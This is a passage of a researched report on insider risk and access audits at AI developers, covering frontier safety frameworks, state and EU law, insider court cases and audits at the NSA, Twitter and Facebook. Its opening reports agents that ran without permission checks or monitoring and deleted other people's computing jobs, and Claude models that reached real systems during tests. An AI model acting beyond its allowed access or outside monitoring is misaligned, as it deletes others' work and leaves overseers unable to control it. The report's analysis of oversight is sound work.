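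The second case, in April 2026, was closer to insider theft. Contractors at a data-labelling supplier exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, and used it for purposes outside their work. The key let them use the model but did not give them its weights. Their improper access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside report and closed it within 90 minutes, Clubic reports. It also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but its own monitoring had not detected the access.

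Agents caused the third incident. An employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had removed, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff discovered them only after an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. An agent that quietly copied a file might have gone unnoticed for longer. In the August report, Anthropic conceded that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on its most sensitive machines.

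A fourth set of failures came to light on 30 July, when, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. An outside supplier's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. By thezvi's account, they had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. At the end of August it announced that it had extended monitoring to most internal use of agents and was planning controls on running agents with weakened safeguards. It also planned an independent review with METR.

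Chance or outsiders played a part in three of these four discoveries, and the published accounts credit none of them to a compliance auditor. Anthropic sensibly concluded from the contractor failure that similar undiscovered problems were more likely. It raised its risk estimate for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and applied the higher rating to February as well. The February estimate had rested partly on a safeguard that was not switched on for some of the people using the models.

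The disclosures nevertheless count in the policy's favour. A SOC 3 report or a certificate would not have included these failures, and thezvi, who criticises much of the August report, thought better of Anthropic for publishing it. A competitor that reports no failures may not have looked for them, or may have no policy that requires it to disclose them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework*, which it rewrote in April 2025. For models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, the framework calls for security controls that include least privilege, and for third-party auditors to validate security controls regularly. As written, this is closer to an audit of access than Anthropic's procedural review, because the auditor would examine the controls themselves. But unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework doesn't specify which insiders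 the controls must stop, so two auditors could test against quite different kinds of employees and both report that the controls were sound.

Google DeepMind ties its *Frontier Safety Framework* to the RAND levels. The September 2025 version recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research. SL3 is the first level that RAND designed to stop insiders, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology could meet the recommendation with no defence designed for a dishonest employee. Anthropic reached much the same position when it excluded employees with access from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. Google DeepMind's framework largely leaves the company to decide when to involve outside experts.

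An auditor would find Google DeepMind's framework the easiest of the three to test for insider protection, because RAND lists the measures for each security level. OpenAI's has the clearest commitment to an outside security audit. Anthropic has published far more than the other two about how its controls have worked in practice, including when they failed.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers of the largest models that have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", and its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and it lets each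 company decide how strong its protections against insiders should be. A developer could comply by explaining that its protections stop basic insiders but not sophisticated ones.

The law does give published promises some force. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the law. A developer that claimed to require two approvals for every copy of its weights, and didn't, would be taking a legal risk. That risk may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic deals with such legal duties outside its Responsible Scaling Policy and lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside it, so a review of one would not necessarily cover the other.

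Companies must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, to California as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. An employee could therefore take a company's best model to a competitor without the company having to tell the state under that provision.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law, SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither law requires an annual independent audit. California's legislature passed a bill requiring one, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

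The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about insiders. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. This covers the people whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out. The code does not specify how capable an insider a company must be able to stop.

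The code's provisions on outside checks are more cautious. Independent evaluators should generally test what the riskiest models can do, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. For security, the code calls for independent external reviews where a company lacks the expertise to assess its own defences. A large developer with a strong security team could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need such a review, even though the main reason for using an outsider isn't their expertise.

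In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a standing audit because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could observe how staff approve requests for access to model weights, but only if their job included checking on the people who handle the models as well as testing the models.

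## Insider cases at AI companies

At least three employees of leading AI developers have faced court cases over suspected theft or eavesdropping. A jury convicted one, another awaits trial, and the third faced a civil lawsuit from his employer. Their cases allow a rough test of what an access audit could have detected. The relevant questions are whether the person had authorized access, which control was an obstacle, how the company found out, and whether an ordinary audit sample, which checks 25 accounts or alerts against the company's own rules, would have shown anything wrong.

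### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains and serves AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' chips, machines and software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). On 21 May 2022 he began moving some of it to a personal cloud account. He copied text from internal documents into new files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued on and off until spring 2023. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

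Within a month of the first upload, Ding was corresponding with the head of a Chinese start-up who had offered him a job as chief technology officer. Starting in October 2022, he spent five months in China, where he joined investor meetings for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

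Google had most of the controls an auditor looks for. Staff used badges and two-factor login, and only registered devices could join the network. A data loss prevention system logged certain transfers. Google compared the location of each login with the employee's badge records and automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. An auditor who sampled these controls in 2022 might well have found all of them working.

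Google first caught Ding over a later, smaller upload, which he made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files, and he kept his network access for another three weeks. During that time he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned on 26 December.

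Three days after the resignation, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first made 19 months earlier. Investigators also watched video from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scan Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this to make it look as if he was at work.

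An auditor who checked the accounts of 25 people chosen at random from a workforce of 160,000 would have had about a 1 in 6,400 chance of including Ding. If the auditor had picked him, his access would have matched his job as an engineer. Ding would also have passed the leaver test, since Google cut off his access a week before his last day and collected his laptop six days later.

Google detected an upload by Ding in December 2023, interviewed him within six days and obtained a signed statement. But it apparently accepted his word about what else he had taken, although its own logs recorded his earlier transfers. An auditor who sampled this alert would have seen a file that looked well handled. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to ask whether investigators search a person's earlier transfers before closing a case.

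The badge scans would also have looked normal in a sample of entry records, because the badge was valid and belonged to a current employee. Google's automatic comparison of badges and logins was a better control for this. Prosecutors do not say in the indictment whether this comparison raised a warning in December.

Ding's lawyers described a weakness that an access audit is well suited to find. They argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The lawyers also said that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. An auditor could test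 this by choosing a document the company considers secret and listing everyone who can open it. Narrower access would have made theft harder for thousands of other people but done little to stop Ding, who needed much of the material for his work.

The verdict doesn't show how good Google's restrictions were. According to the defence, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026), jurors found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 trade secrets it claimed, but convicted on every count. They may have rejected some of the 97 because too many people could read them, but the defence had also argued that some of the information was already public in patents.

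The January 2026 verdict found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions remain, and in June the judge had described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

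On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. The maximum prison sentence was ten years for each count. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the additional fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity would deter others. The judge disagreed and cited deterrence as one reason for prison. By October, Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

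### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025, xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had downloaded confidential material about its Grok models and left for a competitor. Li also reportedly deleted logs to hide what he had done, according to *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, a September 2025 opinion column in SC Media. The column gives xAI's account without Li's response, so it does not establish what he did.

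If the allegations are true, Li, like Ding, was a trusted engineer who used access that came with the job shortly before leaving it. For an auditor, that is the most important similarity between the cases. xAI would have passed the leaver test as long as it closed Li's accounts on time. A better test would sample engineers who resigned and check whether anyone looked at their downloads from the weeks before they gave notice.

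Whether the alleged deletion of logs points to a weakness in access controls depends on where the logs were stored. If Li erased records on his own laptop, a central copy could have survived, and an auditor who checked that employees cannot alter the central logs would have been right to pass the control. If he could erase the company's only copy, an auditor could have found that weakness in advance, without suspecting anyone, by checking who had permission to delete records.

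One unproved case is not enough to support the SC Media columnist's conclusion that insiders who work around controls make traditional monitoring "largely ineffective". Google's monitoring failed to stop Ding in time, but its records later gave investigators a detailed history of his uploads.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Staff found it during a routine check, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to an employee, whom it reported to the FBI and dismissed.

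Federal agents arrested that employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. No court has found the following allegations to be true.

Investigators say in the criminal complaint that Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room, KSAT reports. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it about six times in September, but the room had no camera when the recorder was put there. OpenAI then installed one, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company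 offices*.

In a later filing opposing his release, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his laptop, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. He had uploaded some to Dropbox, a file-sharing service, and had made transcripts with AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Prosecutors also said his phone held photographs of a confidential document about a partnership. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that at least one was of a meeting with a foreign government.

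These later figures don't fit easily with OpenAI's initial conclusion that the recorder had been in place for about two days. If Alfozan recorded meetings for three weeks, he must have planted a device earlier or used another one, and nobody noticed it.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations do not contradict this, because they concern conversations and a photographed document. But the statement did not address other kinds of confidential information, and the Justice Department says that staff often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and business development.

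Alfozan's motive remains in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project. In their October filing, they acknowledged that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. On 19 October, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. By late November he was free on a $1 million bond, with a trial expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

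Of the three cases, this one involves the clearest breach of an access rule, if the complaint is accurate. How an auditor could have found the weakness beforehand depends on how the door was secured. If it had a badge reader that accepted Alfozan's badge, comparing the reader's permissions with the list of authorised people would have revealed the discrepancy. If the door had no lock, only an instruction to staff restricted entry, and an auditor would have had to try the door as well as read the policy to find the weakness.

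The auditor would also have needed a reason to inspect that corridor, and the public description of OpenAI's SOC 2 report doesn't mention executive meeting rooms. The latest report covers the year to 30 June 2026, which ended two months before the earliest recordings that prosecutors describe. Alfozan was hired during that year, so a sample of background checks might have included him. The auditor would have checked that the screening took place, which is weak evidence of what a person will do a year later.

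Alfozan also allegedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, their capacity, executives' calendars and a visit by Saudi officials. The tool was for employees, so he had permission to use it, and an auditor who checked the list of users would have found nothing wrong. The risk is that a tool that searches calendars, messages and documents together can assemble in a minute what an employee would otherwise need days to find. A more useful audit step would be to log in as an ordinary product engineer and ask the tool where the executives will be meeting next week.

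### Who could read OpenAI's code

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that access to the company's information had long been too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to the Reuters report, which NDTV carried in November 2026. Anyone who could open the repository could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The five also said that much research documentation was once stored on GitHub and Slack, where a determined person could find it.

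The same five people said that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, and that some of those employees came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

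OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said that the shared repository does not contain all its code, and that it contains neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. The company has also restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person told Reuters that in August, before the recorder was found, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

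The two accounts overlap more than they conflict. Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have chosen the worst examples. But OpenAI mainly disputes how much of the important material was in the shared repository, and its recent restrictions suggest that access was once broader. Keeping weights elsewhere also does not protect any training methods in the shared code.

A standard sample would probably show none of this. If company policy lets every engineer read the shared repository, all 25 engineers in the sample will have proper approval and the auditor will record no exceptions. The sample would not test whether the policy itself fits the principle of least privilege. An auditor could test this by choosing ten sensitive projects, finding where their code is stored and counting the people who can read each one. That count would also indicate how much an outsider could reach with one stolen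 account. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached the shared repository in July after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

### The three dismissed safety researchers

Four days before prosecutors made the complaint against Alfozan public, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

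Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

A company and an employee accused of leaking could agree on who spoke to whom and still disagree about whether there was a leak. Suppose a company allows a researcher to send METR the test results for an unreleased model. In a chat about those results, the researcher mentions that colleagues doubt one of them and that the release is two weeks away. The researcher was allowed to talk to the recipient, who was allowed to receive confidential information. Whether the message was a leak depends on whether the permission covered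 what the researcher said and the use of that chat, or only contact between the two people.

The company has a good argument for strict rules. If each employee decides alone what to tell outsiders, the company can't know what has been disclosed, and an employee acting in good faith may reveal something that harms a customer or helps a thief. METR itself treats even the existence of an unreleased model as highly sensitive. The researchers' argument is also strong, because an evaluator who hears only what management has approved is less likely to learn about management's mistakes.

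An auditor could help prevent this kind of dispute by checking that the company has written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, through which channels and with whose approval. The auditor could then compare a sample of exchanges with those rules. If the rules were vague, the auditor could report that without taking a side. An auditor would find it much harder to judge a complaint about how someone communicated, and outsiders cannot judge one without seeing the messages.

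A company's definition of a leak also affects its measure of insider risk. If staff become afraid to speak to evaluators, the number of unauthorised disclosures may fall and the security programme will look more effective, even though dangerous models could receive less scrutiny. A board that sees only the number of leaks could not detect this.

### The cases compared

The table collects the answers. "Ordinary sample" means a random selection of accounts, approvals or alerts checked against the company's own rules.

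| Case and status | Was the access authorised? | Control most involved | How it came to light | Would an ordinary sample have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads (theft convictions, under appeal) | Yes, to much of the material; copying it to a personal account was not | Data loss prevention and review of logs | Google detected a later upload, then learned of his presentation in Beijing | Very unlikely; it might have shown that too many others could open some documents |
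| Scans of Ding's badge (trial evidence) | The badge was valid, but another person used it | Badge entry and comparison with login location | Investigators watched video from the entrance | No |
| Li's downloads (xAI's allegations) | Apparently, through his job | Monitoring of downloads; protection of logs | The column does not explain | Unlikely, except for a weakness in who could delete logs |
| Alfozan's recordings (alleged; he has pleaded not guilty) | To the building, yes; to the room, no, according to the complaint | Entry to the room, cameras and searches for devices | A routine check, according to the Financial Times | Only if the audit covered the room and its door |
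| OpenAI's shared code repository (employees' accounts, partly disputed) | Yes | Least privilege | Current or former insiders spoke to Reuters | No, if policy allowed the access |
| The three dismissals (disputed) | Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job; OpenAI says the three broke its policies | Rules on disclosure to evaluators | An internal investigation | Only if the rules were specific enough |

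Many of the entries in the last column depend on how the auditor designs the test. Random samples do poorly, but an auditor could have found several of the weaknesses by starting from a valuable item, such as a secret document or a meeting room, and identifying everyone who could reach it. This kind of test takes more work because somebody must first decide which items are valuable. It would still not have exposed Ding, because his access was authorized.

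Three court cases are far too few to estimate how often insiders steal from AI developers, and they include only thefts that somebody discovered and took to court. Three cases would suggest about four thefts in total if companies discover three quarters of them and take every one they discover to court, but sixty if they discover only one in twenty. The cases don't show which figure is closer.

Some methods are also easier to discover than others. Ding uploaded files through a network that kept logs and then spoke at a public event. A cleaner or security guard can find a recorder. Someone who memorised a training method and used it in a new job would leave almost no trace and probably never face a charge, so the known cases may exaggerate the share of thefts that involve files and devices. None of the three court cases is known to involve stolen model weights, which could mean that companies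 protect weights better than documents, that thieves rarely want weights, or that copying weights is harder to detect.

An outsider would need the full audit reports for the periods in question to learn whether audits made a difference. Google's reports for 2022 and 2023 might show whether the audited systems held the documents Ding copied, and whether an auditor had already noted that too many people could open them. OpenAI's next report will cover September 2026 if it starts where the last one ended, but its public summary doesn't have to mention the conference room.

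## Audits at other organisations that had insider failures

No AI developer has yet published a detailed audit of its access controls that outsiders could compare with a known insider case. The US National Security Agency (NSA), Twitter and Facebook each have both an audit and an insider failure on the public record, although parts of the documents are blacked out.

### The NSA after Edward Snowden

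Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems between August 2012 and May 2013. After the first disclosures that June, the agency began a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually included 40 measures against insiders. In June 2015 it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them.

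Congress told the Defense Department's inspector general, a watchdog outside the NSA, to find out whether the agency had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The inspector general's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports the findings. The inspectors chose seven measures that they thought carried a higher risk, all related to privileged access for people such as system administrators. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

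| Measure | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | In place, with tiers of access according to task |
| Count the system administrators | In place |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place; it did not cover all high-risk users |
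| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective; it did not cover everyone with privileged access |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective; the number rose |

Before the Snowden leaks, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the figures by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency revoked this access for some users and made them reapply with a justification. This gave the agency its first usable count, which it reported as a reduction when it should have treated it as a starting point. The number then rose steadily until at least May 2016.

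Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move files on or off a system. The manually kept list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials estimated the old total, and admitted they could not support the estimate. In early 2014 they required everyone to apply again. Fewer people applied than officials had estimated, and the agency declared the measure complete. The real figures are redacted, but if officials had estimated 1,000 agents and received 700 applications, they could have reported a cut of 300 without being able to show that the number had fallen at all.

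The Department of Defense Inspector General attributed the problems to the lack of a strategy for carrying out the measures and judging when each was finished. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the inspectors that the agency had prioritised acting over assessing specific risks. The NSA responded that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that no measure can eliminate insider risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". Urgency is a fair defence of what the agency did in the summer of 2013, but a weaker defence of the claims to Congress two years later, because officials wrote some of the internal reports on the measures only after declaring them complete.

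### What full access added

The inspectors could check the agency's controls directly rather than start from its description of them. They tried to get into server racks, tested whether the login controls kept administrators out of systems they were not approved to use, and asked privileged users how they had got their access. When officials could not produce the old figures after repeated requests, the inspectors used statistics in internal emails to reconstruct later ones.

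A hired auditor could do all of this if the client agreed, but the NSA could not choose an easier question for its inspectors. If it had hired a firm to test only whether people reapplied for privileged access, the auditor might have drawn 25 names, found a request and a justification for each, and accurately reported no exceptions while the total kept rising. The inspectors had to say whether the measures achieved their purpose, and they concluded that the NSA's actions "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", as quoted by Federal Times.

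The auditors could not recover a lost spreadsheet, so nobody knows how many privileged users the NSA had when Snowden was copying files. They chose the four sites by judgement, so finding unlocked racks at three of them does not give a rate for the whole agency. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) covered the report as newly declassified in June 2017, ten months after the inspector general signed it.

### Twitter's assessments and its staff

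The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, acted against Twitter after hackers entered its internal systems, read private messages to followers and sent false messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. Twitter paid no penalty but accepted an order in 2011, according to the California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026). The order required Twitter to maintain a security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year, according to ASIS International.

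Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015, while that order was in force. Collins (2026) reports that his job managing media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa gave him a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data. He passed confidential information about two Saudi dissidents to a senior Saudi official, who wired him $300,000. Prosecutors also charged a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, with acting for Saudi Arabia.

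A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he was sentenced to more than three years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). One of the charges concerned a fake invoice that he made at his home in Seattle while two FBI agents waited downstairs. On 11 June, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) that the government should have tried him on that charge in Seattle, not San Francisco, and sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling concerned only where to try the invoice charge and did not question that he had sold the data.

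Abouammo's access came with his job, as Linwei Ding's did at Google, so comparing his permissions with his role would have revealed nothing. The assessor could have noticed a problem only by picking some of the users he looked up and asking what business reason he had for each, which requires a log of the lookups.

Twitter may not have had adequate logs, at least later on. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became its head of security in November 2020, sent a disclosure to the FTC and two other government bodies in July 2022, after the company dismissed him. According to Nextgov's *Whistleblower Explains How Twitter Easily Skirted FTC’s Data Security Enforcement* (2022), he told a Senate committee that Twitter understood only about 20% of the data it collected and that about half the staff, thousands of people, could reach most of the rest. When senators asked in writing whether the company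 could tell if an employee had looked at user data improperly, Zatko replied in *Questions for the Record* (2022), "In general no." He added that every engineer got access to the live service on joining, and that engineers had told him anyone with this access could work out how to post as any user.

Zatko also explained how Twitter could still satisfy the FTC. He said many of the evaluations were interview questions, along the lines of "Did you make things better? Yes, we did, okay, check." Auditors hired by Twitter conducted a fair number of the interviews. If the FTC asked about a weakness, Twitter might describe one system where it had fixed the problem and let the agency assume it had fixed the others too. He said a privacy executive told him that when the FTC asked whether Twitter deleted the data of users who left, the company replied that it "deactivated" them.

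Twitter disputed this. According to CNN's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, it pointed to the outside audits it had filed with the FTC and said Zatko had taken no part in them and did not fully understand the company's obligations. After the hearing, a spokesperson called his allegations "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the company did not identify any.

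Zatko had reason to resent Twitter, and some of his claims were second-hand. But he was responsible for security, and his claim about engineers' access was specific enough for the company to contradict it with a number. Given Twitter's reply, both sides could be right, since assessors could have found that Twitter had the kind of security programme the order required while thousands of employees could still open data they did not need. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the assessors counted those employees.

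### Facebook's clean assessment

Facebook accepted a similar order in 2012, which required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Renda reports that the accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that the company's analysis of privacy risks and its efforts to protect user data were adequate.

During those two years Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. An outside developer had collected the data through a personality quiz, which gathered information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook had given the developer permission to run the quiz, so the case is a borderline example of insider risk, closer to a supplier misusing authorised access than to a dishonest employee.

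Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC finished its work. It is unclear whether Facebook told the assessors, or whether PwC found out and omitted the misuse from its report, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. If Facebook did not tell PwC, the assessors relied too heavily on managers for information. If PwC knew, it either considered the incident irrelevant to the criteria or failed to report something that mattered.

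The FTC had led people to expect more. One of its officials explained in 2011 that a security audit deals with unauthorised access, while a privacy audit deals with authorised access as well. A privacy audit of that kind would have covered both the quiz developer and someone like Abouammo. Another official predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The finished documents fell short of these descriptions, which is a good example of the expectations gap.

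### Relying on what managers assert

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the published versions of the Google and Facebook assessments. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), she traced their weakness to both companies' choice of an attestation as the type of engagement. In the worst case, an attestation is circular because the assessor certifies that a company has a reasonable privacy programme by relying on its managers' assertion that it does.

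Google's managers reduced their programme to seven points, including that Google had a written programme, that particular employees worked on it, and that the company assessed privacy risks and adjusted the programme as its business changed. The assessor then looked for some evidence of each point, such as a published policy, training for some employees or a form for managers to fill in when a problem arose. A company could do all seven badly and still pass. Gray also doubted that one assessment, 22 pages long in its public version, could show much about businesses as different as email, video and driverless cars.

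Assessors' wording can make an assessment sound more demanding than it was. Google's assessor "independently tested" every control, but auditors may count inquiry alone as a test. Gray quotes a security writer who contrasts checking that a company has a password policy with trying to set up an account with a weak password.

Managers' omissions are harder for an assessor to notice than their errors. Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and managers are unlikely to assert anything about a problem they have not seen. An assessor would do better to start with a map of where personal data enters, moves and leaves, with a list of everyone who can access it, including third parties. Gray saw no sign of such a map in either company's assessment. At Facebook, it might have led an assessor to the quiz developers.

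Gray worked from heavily redacted documents, so some of the tests that seemed missing may have been redacted. The fault lies less in attestation itself than in how the companies used it. Gray says a properly designed attestation with enough detail looks very much like an audit. IAPP reports that PwC appeared to concede to the New York Times that an assessment measures a company against a standard the company sets.

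Gray thinks the Facebook assessments were probably SOC 2 engagements, which makes them directly relevant to AI developers. Facebook's managers wrote their own criteria, so an ordinary SOC 2 examination is stricter in that respect. But managers choose the controls in both cases, so both can miss the same problems.

### What later orders changed

The FTC had begun to tighten its terms for assessments before Gray wrote. In 2017 it accused Upromise, a company whose browser toolbar collected data on its users, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The new order required the FTC's advance approval of the assessor, the scope and the design. The FTC's 2016 order against the marketing company Herbalife also let it object to the auditor's work plan and budget, and dismiss the auditor. Gray wanted the FTC to go further and hire and direct the assessors itself, with the company paying.

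A federal appeals court also pushed the FTC to change its orders when it struck one down as "unenforceably vague". The agency told its staff to review its orders, and later ones set out much more clearly what a company must do, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook addressed the central weakness by requiring assessors to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, rather than rely primarily on managers' assertions.

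In May 2022, the FTC alleged that Twitter had broken an earlier order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security. Outsiders had been assessing Twitter's programme for a decade by then, though the alleged misuse was by the company and not by a member of staff. Twitter paid $150 million and received a new order, which runs until 2042, restricts how the company uses data and requires regular outside assessments.

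The stricter terms led to a dispute about the assessor's independence. In July 2023 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked a court to end the order. In a filing quoted by the conservative blog HotAir (2023), X said that a partner at its assessor, Ernst & Young, had testified under oath to improper FTC pressure over the result. This is X's description of the testimony. According to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*, the judge denied the request without ruling on the allegation, essentially because he lacked authority to change an FTC order. The worry is still reasonable, because an assessor who answers to a regulator that is also investigating the company may feel pressure to find fault, while reliance on the company's fees may create the opposite pressure.

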